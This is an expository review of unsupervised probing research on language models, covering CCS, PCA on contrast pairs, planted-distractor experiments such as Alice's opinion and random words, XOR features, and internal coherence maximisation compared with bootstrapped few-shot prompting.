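Dropping the consistency loss lowers performance by at most six points, while dropping the confidence loss lowers it by 26 to 35. This is odd if the method works by exploiting the logic of truth, because the consistency loss is the term that encodes that logic.

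The confidence loss appears to do more than its usual purpose of ruling out the useless probe that answers 0.5 to everything. A linear probe without an offset gives 0.5 everywhere if θ has zero length or points in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. Such directions always exist when there are fewer texts than entries in an activation. Schouten and Bloem prevented the first case by fixing the length of θ at one and the second by discarding the directions without variation. With either change or both, the consistency loss alone still gave average accuracies of only 58 to 77%.

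The confidence loss probably pushes probes towards the leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, because a probe of fixed length can produce probabilities near 0 or 1 only by pointing where the activations spread widely. To test this, Schouten and Bloem measured how much of each learned direction lay within these components. On the IMDb reviews, probes trained only for consistency lay almost entirely outside them. Adding the confidence loss moved the probes towards them, and probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For comparison, two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016.

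A numerical example shows why consistency needs this help. Along a direction with hardly any variance, the two texts of a pair might have projections of 0.01 and 0.03. These have the same sign, so the direction is not contrastive. The sigmoid turns them into probabilities of 0.5025 and 0.5075, which add up to 1.01, for a consistency loss of 0.0001. Along a direction that does separate the two texts, the projections might be 3 and −2. The probabilities are then 0.953 and 0.119, which add up to 1.072, and the loss is 0.005, about fifty times higher. The meaningless direction has the lower loss because its projections are small, which puts both probabilities close to 0.5.

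The confidence loss corrects this by favouring large projections, but it favours them everywhere, including where the contrastive feature happens to be a faint one. What one really wants, Schouten and Bloem argue, is consistency relative to the variance along the direction. A simple version divides the square of the sum of the two projections by the sum of their squares:

(X + Y)² / (X² + Y²)

This ratio is 0 when the projections are exact opposites and 2 when they are identical, and unrelated projections average about 1. The near-empty direction gets 0.0016/0.001 = 1.6 and the informative one gets 1/13 ≈ 0.08, so the informative direction now scores better. Schouten and Bloem build an eigenvalue method on this idea. The ratio stops a direction from scoring well just because its projections are small, but if two features both reverse exactly within every pair, it is 0 for both and can't distinguish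 them.

### Do CCS and PCA find the same thing?

Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's observation that PCA on contrast differences was roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' original results. Two methods with similar accuracy can still get different questions right, so Farquhar and colleagues also counted how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer.

Two accurate methods will agree on many questions even if they make their mistakes independently. If each is 80% accurate, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts in every case they examined, and took this as a sign that the consistency condition "does not do much".

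The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Some questions are harder than others, and almost any two sensible classifiers will tend to fail on the same ones, so they can easily agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. PCA also doesn't quite ignore consistency, contrary to what Farquhar and colleagues say, because the term −2E[XY] rewards it. Two methods with overlapping criteria ought to give similar answers. The results at the full stop also show that the two methods can differ, with CCS at 98% on city locations and PCA at 51%.

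The comparison is evidence against the idea that CCS works because the logic of negation singles out truth. If that were the reason, a method that doesn't use probabilities should have done much worse. Both methods reward large, opposite projections, which many features besides truth can produce.

### How a shared distractor survives

A CCS probe can track Alice's opinion only by detecting whether the attached answer matches it. A little algebra shows how subtraction and centring remove the opinion itself but preserve this match.

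Let *a* be the attached answer, *o* Alice's opinion and *c* the correct answer, each +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The product *ao* is then +1 when the attached answer agrees with Alice and −1 when it does not. Such a product is the counterpart of the exclusive or ("XOR"). In the same way, *ac* is +1 when the text is true. Now suppose the network adds up one vector for each of these quantities:

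φ = *a*A + *o*O + *c*C + *ao*M + *ac*T

Here M is the direction for "agrees with Alice" and T the direction for truth. Subtracting the "No" text (*a* = −1) from the "Yes" text (*a* = +1) gives

φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻) = 2A + 2*o*M + 2*c*T

The vectors O and C cancel because both texts share them. If the opinions and the correct answers are balanced, the average of these differences is 2A, which centring removes. This leaves 2*o*M + 2*c*T. Truth and agreement with Alice now contribute in the same way, so the longer of the vectors M and T determines the direction of greatest variance.

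*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* works through a similar derivation with a few more combinations and concludes that a probe can get a low CCS loss from any remaining term, with a bias towards the most salient one. M may not have much to do with Alice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the attached answer.

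### A worked example with two features

Suppose T and M are at right angles and M is twice as long. Write *t* for whether the "Yes" text is true and *s* for whether it agrees with Alice, each +1 or −1 and equally often either. Leaving out everything the two texts share, the activations of a pair are

φ̃(x⁺) = (*t*, 2*s*)  and  φ̃(x⁻) = −(*t*, 2*s*)

| | Probe along *t* | Probe along *s* |
|---|---|---|
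| Projections of the two texts | 1 and −1 | 2 and −2 |
| Variance of the differences | 4 | 16 |
| Consistency loss | 0 | 0 |
| CCS loss, probe of length 1 | σ(−1)² ≈ 0.072 | σ(−2)² ≈ 0.014 |
| CCS loss, probe of length 5 | about 4 × 10⁻⁵ | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

If *t* and *s* are independent, the first principal component is the *s* direction. Among CCS probes of a fixed length, the one in this direction also has the lowest loss. Both features are perfectly consistent, so they differ only in confidence loss.

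In practice nothing fixes the length of a CCS probe, and both losses approach zero as the weights grow. The lowest possible loss therefore no longer distinguishes the features, as the theorems of Farquhar and colleagues would suggest, but training still does. When a probe (θ₁, θ₂) with no offset is trained by gradient descent in small steps, the largest losses come from pairs in which the two features push the probe's sum in opposite directions. Training reduces those losses by shrinking the weaker contribution until only the stronger one is left. The probe ends up on truth if θ₁ is initially more than twice the size of θ₂, and on agreement with Alice if it is less than twice. If the starting direction is random, the probe has about a 30% chance of ending up on truth.

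Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which makes the problem worse here. After equally long training, a probe on truth still has about four times the loss of a probe on *s*. Picking the lowest loss therefore returns *s* unless all ten runs start near truth, which has a probability of about 5 in a million. The percentages would not carry over to real activations, which have thousands of dimensions, but Farquhar and colleagues found in some of their experiments that CCS probes split into two groups depending only on the random start.

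If *t* and *s* are independent, they match in half of the pairs, so the *s* probe is 50% accurate on truth, and anyone with a few labels would notice that something was wrong. If their correlation is 0.6, they match in (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% of pairs. The first principal component then tilts about 19 degrees towards truth, but *s* still determines the sign of every projection, so the probe is right about truth in 80% of pairs and agrees with Alice on all of them. On a benchmark it would look like a decent but imperfect truth probe, and its errors would fall on exactly the questions that Alice gets wrong.

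PCA on contrasting pairs is still one of two prominent ways to get a concept direction, according to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), which also notes reports that the other often does better. The other method subtracts the average activation of negative examples from that of positive ones, so it requires labels. In the worked example, the averages for true and false texts differ by (2, 0) when *t* and *s* are independent, because the distractor averages out, however prominent it is. With a correlation of 0.6 they differ by (2, 2.4), and a probe along that direction again takes its sign from *s*. Labels used in this simple way therefore protect against a prominent distractor only when it is uncorrelated with the truth.

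### Do models represent exclusive-ors of arbitrary features?

The example assumes that the model has a direction M. Marks doubted this in the forum discussion and ran experiments to prove Rohin Shah, the co-author who replied, wrong, but the results supported Shah. The experiments, reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024), used statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, with "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks then tested whether linear probes trained with labels could read several properties from the model's activations at the final full stop, at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B.

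One of the properties was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word *not*". A model has no obvious use for this combination, yet a probe could read it almost perfectly, along with every other XOR that Marks tried. In a variation similar to what happens in CCS, Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, so that a linear probe could not tell them apart. Probes could still read the XORs that involved negation.

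Marks tested whether any large network would contain such directions by chance by shuffling the weights within each parameter of the model and repeating the probing. From the results, Marks concluded that chance alone did not explain the directions.

The finding is awkward if taken at face value, because XORs can themselves be combined, so twenty basic features would yield more than a million combinations. The earlier objection about accuracy on new data also applies. In the same experiments, a truth probe trained only on statements that began with "Alice:" worked well on those that began with "Bob:", though transfer from unnegated to negated statements was less successful.

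Marks's plots fit Shah's answer that basic features are more prominent than their combinations. Negation lay along the first principal component and the speaker's name along the third, while their XOR began to appear only at the sixth.

Faint XORs have several possible explanations. Marks favored the explanation that a probe adds up weak signals from many other features that are slightly correlated with the combination. Another suggestion, from the comments, is that the model computes many combinations early because it doesn't yet have the information to select the useful ones. A third is interference. If the model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, the vector for the attached answer might shift slightly depending on Alice's opinion, becoming A + *o*ε instead of A. The contribution to the activation is then *a*(A + *o*ε) = *a*A + *ao*ε, and the second term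 is an XOR direction that nothing in the model needs to use. An advantage of this explanation is that it predicts that most such directions are weak.

The evidence doesn't establish that models represent all XORs. The main experiments used one model and small data sets, and some accuracies were well below 50%, which Marks traced to a dependence between the training and test statements. A rerun with 10,000 inputs served as a check on that problem. A commenter tried to reproduce the effect on a different model, using a speaker's name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. Accuracy was above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR, and the commenter described the result as preliminary.

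The size of these directions matters more to an unsupervised search than their existence. Shah argued that it makes sense for a model to track what is true according to Alice, but not the XOR of truth with a random word. Marks agreed that features of the first kind might be few enough to manage. But once centring has removed the attached answer's own direction, a combination that is negligible for a probe trained with labels can be the largest feature left. Marks accepted that Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with planted distractors show this happening.

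### Is "most prominent" an explanation?

The claim that searches find the most prominent feature can be circular. Farquhar and colleagues at one point describe the most prominent feature as the one "favoured by inductive biases". If that is what "most prominent" means, then whatever feature a search finds is the most prominent one, and the claim can't be false. It explains the result only if someone measures prominence in a way that doesn't depend on what the search finds.

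In recent work, Canavan and colleagues ran several methods on political statements that could be sort​ed by either factual correctness or political leaning. Most methods did well when the prompt asked for political leaning and badly when it asked for correctness, which they attribute to political leaning being more salient. This is plausible, but if the only evidence of its salience is that the methods found it, the explanation just restates the result. To test the explanation, one could use labels to find a direction for each feature, measure the variance of the contrast differences along both, and predict which feature the search will find before running it.

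The prediction that a search will find the feature with the most variance can hardly fail for PCA once one knows which feature lies along the first component. It can fail for CCS, and the data from Llama-2-7b contain both outcomes. On COPA, read at the answer token, the first component of the differences is 54% accurate on truth and the second is 71% accurate. The median CCS run scores 55%, as expected if it followed the larger feature. On city locations, read at the full stop, truth is again in the second component, but CCS finds it. High variance therefore strongly influences what CCS finds but does not fully determine it. The feature also has to be contrastive, so CCS can settle on a direction with less variance if it reverses more cleanly within each pair.

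Experiments that change a feature's prominence also avoid circular reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many times the text repeated Alice's opinion. In one model, the search did not settle on her opinion when the text mentioned it once, but did when the text repeated it several times. Because the researchers controlled the number of repetitions, they did not have to define prominence by the search's result.

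Variance is an imperfect measure of salience because it depends on the units as well as the data. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation, a common step before probing, would turn (*t*, 2*s*) into (*t*, *s*) and give the two features equal variance. In a real network, each feature is spread over many coordinates, so rescaling does not equalize the variances so neatly, but it can still change which feature has the most. Any claim about salience should therefore specify the layer, the token, the data and the scaling.

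Which feature is most prominent can depend heavily on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used labels to track two directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One separates true from false statements in general. The other does so for plain statements but gives the opposite answer for negated ones, so it represents the XOR of truth and negation. At layer 7, the XOR direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction accounted for more. These figures come from labelled data rather than an unsupervised search, so they can be used to predict what a search would find. On a mixture of plain and negated statements, it should tend to return the XOR at layer 7 and truth itself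 some layers later. Poulis and colleagues trained all their probes with labels, so they did not test this prediction.

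## What happens when a competing feature is planted in the data?

Researchers who plant a competing feature know which texts contain it, so they can check whether a search has found it. In each of three experiments, Farquhar and colleagues ran the same searches on a default version of a data set, close to the one Burns and colleagues had used, and on a modified version with a competing feature in the prompt.

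The experiments used three older language models. The first, T5-11B, is an 11-billion-parameter model from 2020 that Burns and colleagues had also tested. T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it trained further to follow instructions. Chinchilla-70B, from 2022, has 70 billion parameters. In all three, the activations came from the last token of the text, at layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla and at the encoder's output in the T5 models.

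On each version, they trained CCS, PCA on contrast differences and k-means, using 50 random seeds per method. They reported every run to show how often each outcome occurs, which can't be seen when only the lowest-loss run is kept, as in Burns and colleagues. They used a probe with random weights as a floor and a probe trained with labels as a ceiling. The ceiling is generous because it is the probe's accuracy on its own training examples.

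Farquhar and colleagues scored the probes against both the truth and the planted feature. Both scores matter because a probe that is 50% accurate on the truth may have found the planted feature or nothing recognisable.

### Random words

The main data set was IMDb, a collection of film reviews. The default prompt quoted a review and stated its sentiment, which was "positive" in one member of the contrast pair and "negative" in the other. The modified version added "Banana" after the answer for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half, so both members of a pair ended in the same word.

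With the default prompts, all the unsupervised methods classified sentiment well on Chinchilla. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, or chance. PCA and k-means instead sorted the reviews by the extra word with high accuracy. The CCS runs split into two groups, and a substantial number of them classified the word with 100% accuracy. The runs that missed the word apparently hadn't found sentiment either, since CCS's accuracy on sentiment was at chance.

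When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the first three principal components, the activations still grouped by the sentiment of the reviews as well as by word, but the grouping by word was more prominent.

As with Alice's opinion, a CCS probe can detect the word only in combination with the attached answer. It must put "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed" on one side, and "positive" with "Shed" and "negative" with "Banana" on the other. This grouping doesn't correspond to any ordinary concept.

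The design may exaggerate the damage because the modification also changes where the probe reads. The last token belongs to the answer in the default version but to the extra word in the modified version. Schouten and Bloem's results for PCA at the full stop show that such a change can lower accuracy by itself. A control in which every review ended in "Banana" would separate the effect of position from that of the competing feature. The change in position could explain some of the lost accuracy on sentiment, but not the high accuracy on the extra word.

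The results on other data sets fit the idea that PCA follows the feature with the most variance. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose between two topics for a text, the correct choice stayed on Chinchilla's first principal component and the extra word was on the second, so PCA and k-means still found the correct topic. CCS found the topic in some runs and the word in others. On BoolQ, which has yes–no questions about short passages, the pattern was roughly the same as on the film reviews, except that accuracy was not high even with the default prompts.

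T5-11B gave results similar to Chinchilla's on film reviews and BoolQ, but with lower accuracies. On DBpedia, all the unsupervised methods were near chance with T5-11B. The extra words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, though some CCS runs still found them.

### Alice's stated opinion

Real data sets don't contain reviews that end in "Banana" or "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues next used a distractor closer to ordinary text. They began the prompt by describing Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and added that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. After the review, they inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. They then added the question "What do you think?", followed by "I think it is" and the attached answer.

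On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. This time the CCS runs did not split into two groups. The activations clustered mainly by Alice's opinion, with smaller clusters within those for the review's sentiment. The choice of layer made little difference, and the methods usually found Alice's opinion on BoolQ and DBpedia as well.

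A single mention of Alice's opinion was enough for the searches to follow it in Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed a more emphatic version, so Farquhar and colleagues stated the opinion five times and added, for example, that Alice is sure the reader agrees. Even then, some CCS runs did not follow her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust. The comparison with T5-11B supports this, but it covers only one pair of models.

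As Farquhar and colleagues concede, the probe may only be matching words rather than detecting what Alice believes. None of their versions of this experiment can distinguish between these explanations, because Alice's opinion always repeats the wording of a possible answer ("positive", "true" or "choice 1"). A prompt in which Alice "loved the film" or "walked out halfway" would be a better test. However, word matching cannot explain the experiment with random words, since "Banana" matches neither answer.

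Another objection to the prompt is that, if everyone copies Alice, the most natural way to complete "I think it is" is with her opinion. A probe that follows her might therefore be tracking the answer that the text makes most likely, which would make it less clear that the search has gone wrong. The models' answers to this prompt can partly test this, because a model that always copied Alice would classify about half of the reviews correctly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports these answers for six smaller models. Phi-3 was 92% accurate with Alice's opinion in the prompt and 93% without it, so it was not copying her. Mistral-7B fell from 68% to 59%, so it may have copied her sometimes. Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B were close to 50% with or without her opinion, so their answers don't show whether they copied her.

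### Alice's dislike of companies

In the third experiment, the prompt never states Alice's opinion on the text being classified, so it has to be inferred. Farquhar and colleagues used DBpedia, whose texts fall into fourteen categories such as company, animal and film. Each prompt starts with three solved examples in which Alice chooses between two topics. She is always right in the default version. In the modified version, she is right about an album but wrong about two companies, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. A new text follows, with one of two topics attached as Alice's answer.

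This introduction is the same in every modified prompt, so there is no random word or opinion for the search to find. Instead, the topic varies, and Farquhar and colleagues made half of the texts about companies. A probe that predicts Alice's answers would then be wrong on every text about a company and right on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 50%, which wouldn't show which end of the probe's direction meant "true". They therefore used only the texts on other topics to decide this.

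With the default prompts, the probes on Chinchilla did well on both kinds of text. With the modified prompts, nearly half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answer on companies, while CCS still performed well on the other topics. Ordinary failure is an unlikely explanation, because a bad probe would score near 50% on companies, and these scored near zero. PCA and k-means were mostly unaffected by Alice's answers and remained highly accurate on companies. The activations formed four clusters, one for each combination of correct choice and kind of topic, so a search could have divided them by either one.

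Alice gives no opinion on the final text, so a probe can't track her opinion by matching two words. Of the three experiments, this one is therefore the best evidence that a search can find a character's point of view. But the probe might simply detect the correct choice and reverse it whenever the text is about a company. Even then, the description of Alice must play some part, because the probes did not do this with the default prompts.

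The effect appeared only in Chinchilla. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate on both kinds of text under both prompts. Farquhar and colleagues think repeating Alice's view might have changed this, but did not try it. On T5-11B, the CCS probes were much more accurate on companies than on other topics, where they were about 60% accurate, even with the default prompts. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these probes had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else.

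The same team also looked for a case in which CCS clearly found the beliefs of someone other than a named character. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but most of the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. They still thought their hypothesis was probably right, but they were less confident in it.

### Do the results replicate?

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated all three experiments in 2024 as part of testing a remedy, which normalises the activations separately within clusters. The main model was Mistral-7B, and the experiments with random words and stated opinions also covered Phi-2, Phi-3, Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. The random words came from a large word list, so the outcome did not depend on "Banana" and "Shed". These are the average accuracies on the sentiment of film reviews for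 Mistral-7B, without the remedy:

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| PCA on contrast differences | 51% | 68% |
| Labelled probe | 94% | 85% |

The effect of random words clearly appears again in the replication, and the other models gave comparable results. The labelled probe also fills a gap in the original study. The replication trained its probes on 70% of the reviews and tested them on the other 30%, so the 94% accuracy cannot come from memorising the training labels. Mistral-7B represented the sentiment of new reviews in a form that a linear probe could read, but the unsupervised searches missed it.

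The effect of Alice's opinion was weaker. PCA reached 68% accuracy, whereas a probe that only followed Alice would score 50%, because her opinions were random. Most of the CCS probes were near chance on sentiment, but only a few of them followed Alice. Her opinion seems to have disrupted the search even though most probes didn't learn it. Searches on other models were often disrupted too, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. An average accuracy near 50% therefore shows that a search failed, but finding out whether the probe learned the planted feature requires scoring it against that feature.

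The experiment with companies did not replicate on any of the three models tried. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate on companies, a few were near chance, and none came close to the zero accuracy that a probe following Alice would have. PCA was 100% accurate on companies even with the modified prompts, because the first principal component separated the texts by the correct choice.

The replication suggests model size as the likeliest reason, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's point of view more clearly. Chinchilla is the largest of the six models in the two studies' company experiments and the only one that showed the effect, which fits this explanation. But one large model is little to go on, and the models differ in much besides size. The smaller models also responded strongly to the description of Alice when they answered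 the questions themselves:

| Accuracy of the model's own answers | Companies, default | Companies, modified | Other topics, default | Other topics, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

Llama-3-8B scored 17% on companies, far below chance, so it often gave the answer that Alice would give. These models evidently processed her attitude well enough for it to affect their answers. If size explains the difference, the reason must be that her attitude was less prominent in the activations that the probes read, not that the models failed to process the prompt.

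For Mistral-7B, unsupervised search succeeded. The model's own answers on companies were mostly wrong, but the PCA probe was right every time. Burns and colleagues had hoped for such a probe, one that stays accurate even when the model's output is wrong. It worked here because the correct choice was the most prominent feature, and a researcher without labels could not have known that.

### From planted features to ordinary data

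Farquhar and colleagues assigned the words and opinions at random, so these features could not predict sentiment, and any probe that tracks them has found the wrong thing. The experiments therefore show that a search can miss a concept the model represents and return an irrelevant feature, but they cannot show how often this happens when nobody has planted one.

The planted features were unusually easy to find because each had exactly two values, split the data in half and appeared in every modified prompt. The random words were also at the token where the probe read the activations. Most features of ordinary text are messier. With the default prompts, the searches on Chinchilla easily found sentiment, so film reviews evidently contain no natural distractor that the searches reliably find instead in this model.

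In another respect, the planted features were easier to detect than natural ones. Alice's opinion was unrelated to the truth, but a natural distractor is more likely to be correlated with it, which makes the two harder to tell apart with a few labels. For example, what most people believe is usually correct. Natural distractors can also be hard to notice. If a set of questions happened to begin with either "What" or "Why", nobody would think to check whether a probe was tracking the first word.

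The T5-11B probes that learned to recognise companies are closer to a natural case, because they did so with the default prompts. The researchers had still influenced the outcome by making half of the texts about companies, compared with about 7% in a balanced sample of fourteen categories. A data set assembled for some other purpose could easily have a similar imbalance.

Unmodified data can also contain distractors, such as the pleasant and unpleasant outcomes that Schouten and Bloem found in COPA. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing inference, the accuracy of CCS at the answer token averaged 71% over thirty random starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points. CCS can therefore depend on its starting point even when no feature has been planted, but without a planted feature to score against, it is much harder to tell what the less accurate probes have learned. Canavan and colleagues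 have since planted features of different strengths in mathematics problems and also tested data in which the competing features occur naturally.

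## Do newer methods fail in the same way on more realistic data?

When the data contain a prominent distractor, newer label-free methods mostly find it instead of the intended concept. Tests in 2026 covered methods that don't use activations, and data in which nobody had deliberately added the distractor. Before those tests, one of the newer methods, internal coherence maximisation, had looked like a solution.

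### Internal coherence maximisation, step by step

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in activation space. The researcher starts with unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. ICM searches for True and False labels that do not contradict one another and that the model can predict from the other labelled claims. The researcher then fine-tunes the model on the labelled claims or puts them in a prompt as examples.

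To measure how well the labels predict one another, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. Doing this for every claim and adding up the logarithms gives the mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims)

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ its label and D the whole labelled set. The sum is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model can pick up from examples. Marking every claim True is also an easy pattern, so the score subtracts the number of contradictions, I(D). Two different answers to the same maths problem contradict each other if both carry the label True. The full score is

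U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where the weight α starts at 50 and drops to 20 or 30 if the search is too slow.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Ruling out contradictions leaves one statement labelled True in each opposed pair. If the statements favouring honesty and correct code are labelled True, each label helps the model predict the other. If those favouring honesty and cheating are labelled True, the labels follow no obvious pattern. Labelling those favouring lying and cheating True follows as clear a pattern as the first labelling, but the model gives it a lower probability because it has learned what "harmless" means. Unlike CCS, ICM therefore has a way to tell which side of a split means "true", because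 its labels are words whose meanings the model has learned.

Nobody can check all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of labelling a thousand claims, so ICM improves a labelling bit by bit:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, favouring those that bear logically on claims with labels.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in view of the current ones.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent labels for the two claims involved and keep the best-scoring combination.
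5. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by Δ, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T).

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. The temperature T starts at 10 and falls to near 1 after several thousand rounds. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and less than 1% later on, so the search can recover from a bad start and then settle. Step 4 is needed because contradictions lower the score only slightly. With α at 50, a contradictory pair (which the formula counts twice) lowers the score no more than a drop in one label's probability from 0.90 to about 0.86.

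Mutual predictability partly answers the objection that many prominent features satisfy the consistency condition of CCS, which Wen and colleagues present it as addressing. Labels from coin tosses can have a CCS loss of zero, but they score badly under ICM because no label helps to predict another. However, a model could easily learn from a few examples that the label is True whenever Alice agrees. Mutual predictability limits the search to patterns that the model can recognise, which include prominent distractors.

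### What it recovered and what it missed

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on labels from different sources and compared their accuracy on new examples. The tasks were to judge solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K, judge answers to questions from TruthfulQA, and choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies to requests from the Alpaca data set.

| Accuracy (%) | Supervised labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS probe |
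|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

The supervised labels come from the benchmarks themselves for the first two tasks and from single human annotators for Alpaca. ICM comes within about a point of supervision on the first two tasks and beats it on Alpaca. The comparison with CCS is less fair, because ICM fine-tuned a whole model and CCS only fitted a linear probe. On another task, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote, ICM and prompting with correct labels both reached about 80% accuracy, while human annotators reached 60%.

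The method also worked on a much larger model. Wen and colleagues used a faster variant to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained a reward model (a model that grades answers during training) on the labelled pairs. They used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

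One task was designed to make ICM fail. In each pair of poems, exactly one mentioned the sun, and that poem always counted as the better one. The prompt was only to pick the better poem, and ICM with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than guessing. Any label-free method should fail here, because nothing in the prompt or the data pointed to the sun. The labels probably followed the model's ordinary idea of a good poem instead. The test shows that ICM cannot recover a concept that the model doesn't connect with the question. It doesn't show whether ICM would find truth rather than a more prominent feature when the question is about truth.

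Other researchers have found problems with the headline results. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the published code with settings that Wen's team confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Knowing when to stop at the peak would require correct labels. They also found that the TruthfulQA result may be partly due to leaked information about the correct labels. The consistency check accepted a pair of labels for two answers to the same question only if they matched when the correct labels matched and differed when the correct labels differed, so one obviously false answer could determine the labels for the rest.

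### Much simpler methods do nearly as well

Shrivastava and colleagues then tested how much of ICM was needed to do well on the benchmarks. A few-shot prompt shows a model some solved examples before the question. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of few-shot prompting with correct labels. The example apparently helps by showing what kind of answer the task calls for. On GSM8K, accuracy reached only about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with correct ones.

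Bootstrapped few-shot prompting closes much of that gap. The model first answers every question without examples. Some of these answers, right or wrong, become examples in the next round of prompts, and the new answers become examples in the round after that. In one version, prompts had 8 examples in the second round and 128 in the third. This took about 40 minutes for 1,000 questions, whereas ICM took hours for 256 because it has to process all the earlier labels again for each new one.

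Such a crude procedure does so well mainly because the benchmarks are easy. Their training sets are roughly balanced, every question has a correct answer, and no other feature is more prominent than correctness. Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that matching a few thousand correct labels on this kind of data is not very difficult.

### Maths problems with a professor's opinion

Canavan and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Shrivastava's, built data sets without these conveniences. They compared several ways of giving each claim a truth score:

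- Zero-shot prompting asks the model directly and subtracts the log-probability of the negative answer from that of the positive one.
- Bootstrapped few-shot prompting computes the same score after the rounds described above. It stood in for ICM, which would have cost too much to run.
- CCS and PCA on contrast differences work as in the earlier experiments.
- The easy-to-hard probe learns from correct labels on simple comparisons of two numbers.

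Few-shot prompts with correct labels and a probe trained on correct labels served as ceilings.

The first test used the base model Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained a maths problem from GSM8K, one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues added a feature that favoured one solution, chosen at random. In one version, a professor mentioned in the prompt gave the same numerical answer as one of the solutions. In another, one solution had odd punctuation, such as exclamation marks instead of full stops. In the third, one solution was in the past or future tense.

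| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Odd punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Altered tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement was the most salient of the three features, though they did not measure salience separately. It also differs from the other two because a professor's opinion is normally evidence about the right answer, whereas an exclamation mark is not. The opinion was random here, so a model that used it to judge correctness would make more mistakes. The result therefore shows that the methods are vulnerable to a prominent opinion, but some of the mistakes may arise because the model treats the opinion as evidence.

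### Can the prompt say which concept is wanted?

Without labels, researchers specify the target mainly through the wording of the question. The wording helped little with the political statements mentioned earlier, which most methods sorted by political leaning even with a prompt about correctness. These statements come from LIAR, a data set from the fact-checking site PolitiFact in which correctness and political stance are unrelated.

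The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components. Every method followed stance when the prompt asked about stance, but this is weak evidence that the methods responded to the question, because a method that ignored it and always followed politics would have done the same.

An 8-billion-parameter model may not contain enough information to determine whether many of these statements are true, which would leave the methods little to find. That would explain their low accuracy on correctness, but not why their labels agreed with political stance. It would also make the failure harder to notice, because the labels would look orderly even where the model lacked that information.

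The second data set, Civil Comments, contains readers' comments from news sites. It avoids much of this difficulty because judging whether a comment is sexually explicit takes no knowledge beyond the comment itself. But with a prompt about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. Bootstrapped prompting had failed on LIAR, while the ensembles of principal components succeeded there and failed on Civil Comments. A researcher therefore could not have used success on one data set to choose the right method for the other.

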